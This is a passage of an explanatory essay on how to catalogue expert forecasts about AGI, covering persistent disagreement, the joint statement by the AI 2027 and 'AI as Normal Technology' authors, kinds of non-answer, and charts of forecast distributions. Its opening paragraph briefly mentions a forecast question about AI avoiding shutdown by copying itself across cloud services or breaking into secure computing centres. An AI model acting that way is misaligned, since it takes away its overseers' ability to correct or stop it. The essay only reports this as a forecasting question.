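The best real crux did less than this. It was whether the organisation now called METR would find that AI could operate autonomously. The institute expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 points between two typical participants by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Even this question was ambiguous. One reader asked whether AI counts as able to avoid being shut down if it can copy itself across ordinary cloud services, or whether it has to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

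The groups were closer on a broader question. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, while the concerned group's median was 40%. This suggests that much of their dispute is about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. But this question differed from the earlier one in both the period and the outcomes it covered, so the figures can't show which difference mattered more.

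The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided the whole field is. The result is better evidence that such a gap can persist through weeks of serious discussion.

### Agreement for different reasons

Two other groups with opposing views found that they agreed about more than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In 2025 the five published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They write that the project grew out of a two-day workshop where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

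The first task was to agree on a definition of "strong AGI": AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top human experts, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028? | Yes | Yes |
| What would that show? | Some tests are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores wouldn't mean that AI could easily do the real jobs |
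| Will strong AGI arrive before 2029? | Probably not, but only just | Probably not |
| When will it arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | No date |
| What would limit progress? | Less and less, once AI automates AI research | The need for feedback from the real world |

A catalogue with a yes-or-no column for "strong AGI before 2029" would list all five authors as "no", even though they have different reasons and very different levels of confidence. A forecast with a median of 2030 leaves a substantial chance that strong AGI arrives before 2029, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

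For the joint statement, the authors settled on one definition and went through the same questions, which separate catalogue entries could not do. They found that test scores would do little to show which side is right, and they are now working on measures that might.

### Authors who reject the question

A shared form can also misrepresent people who don't accept its categories. Under AI Impacts' rules, a cataloguer could fairly turn Narayanan and Kapoor's "at least 50 years" into a maximum improbable year of 2075 for strong AGI. But a date for when "an AI" becomes an AGI would omit their main objection. They see AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they think no laboratory could create it just by making a model larger.

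*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*. Pooling their dates would produce a middle ground anyway. The midpoint between 2033 and 2075 is 2054, a date that comes from neither view.

Some respondents who gave the highest growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey also wrote that US GDP might stop being a useful measure in a radically changed world. Some even thought that the United States might no longer exist. The survey's tables report their forecasts without these doubts about what the numbers would mean.

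Broad labels can be just as misleading. Sarma and colleagues summarise expert opinion as four positions, but the views they describe in the three disputes could combine in 12 ways (2 × 2 × 3). "Economic skeptics", for example, may expect AGI soon or much later, because they doubt only that it will change the economy quickly. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hold mixed views. A cataloguer can avoid most of this problem by recording each expert's view on each dispute instead of using the labels.

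These examples are a reason to have several kinds of non-answer. An empty cell could mean any of the following:

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Nobody put the question to this person | FAOL, for a survey respondent who got the HLMI question |
| Not stated | The author wrote about the subject but didn't address this point | International agreements, in the OECD's "Progress Continues" |
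| Never | The author thinks the event won't happen | J. R. Lucas on machine intelligence |
| Rejects the question | The author thinks the question rests on a mistake | Narayanan and Kapoor on AGI as a property of a model alone |
| Answered with an objection | The author gave a number but doubts what it measures | Respondents who thought GDP might lose its meaning |

An entry of "rejects the question" is no more useful than a blank unless a note gives the author's reason. Such entries should also be rare, because authors could use them to avoid every testable claim, and because the joint statement shows that people who dislike a term can still answer many questions about it.

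### Displays that keep disagreement visible

A chart can show both how uncertain each forecaster is and how much forecasters disagree. Ord reproduces one from 2023 that overlays forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the transparent shading shows that their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a great deal. Readers would miss that overlap if the chart showed only the medians, and they couldn't tell the three forecasts apart if it pooled them into one curve.

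That method becomes unreadable with hundreds of forecasters. For the AI Impacts surveys, Ord uses a chart with a thin line for each researcher and a thick line for the combined forecast. The chart shows that few individual forecasts follow the combined one.

For people who don't read charts of distributions, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| When AI matches top experts | Kokotajlo's probability |
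|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The table is much easier to understand than a curve, and it doesn't single out one year. It also shows that the most likely term has only about a one-in-three chance.

None of these displays shows why people disagree. Two forecasters can have identical curves for different reasons, such as if one expects slow technical progress and the other expects a treaty. To show the reasons, a catalogue needs a table of assumptions beside the chart, with one row per author and one column per dispute. The table will have gaps, and readers need to see them, because two authors who agree in the only column they both filled in may disagree on the other disputes.

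A catalogue should also record each author's own view separately from their view after considering everyone else's. Ord recommends responding to expert disagreement by adopting a broad distribution. This is sensible for planning, but it could make later catalogues less informative. If the authors who expected AGI in 2030 and 2050 both adopted their pooled forecast, each would have a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 10.4 years. The catalogue's summary would stay the same, but its entries would no longer show any disagreement between them.

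One commenter on Ord's post distinguishes their independent forecast from the one they reach after taking other experts into account, which is slightly wider and has a later median. The commenter usually states probabilities close to the independent forecast, so that other people don't unknowingly copy a number that was itself partly copied. A catalogue could record both forecasts in separate columns.
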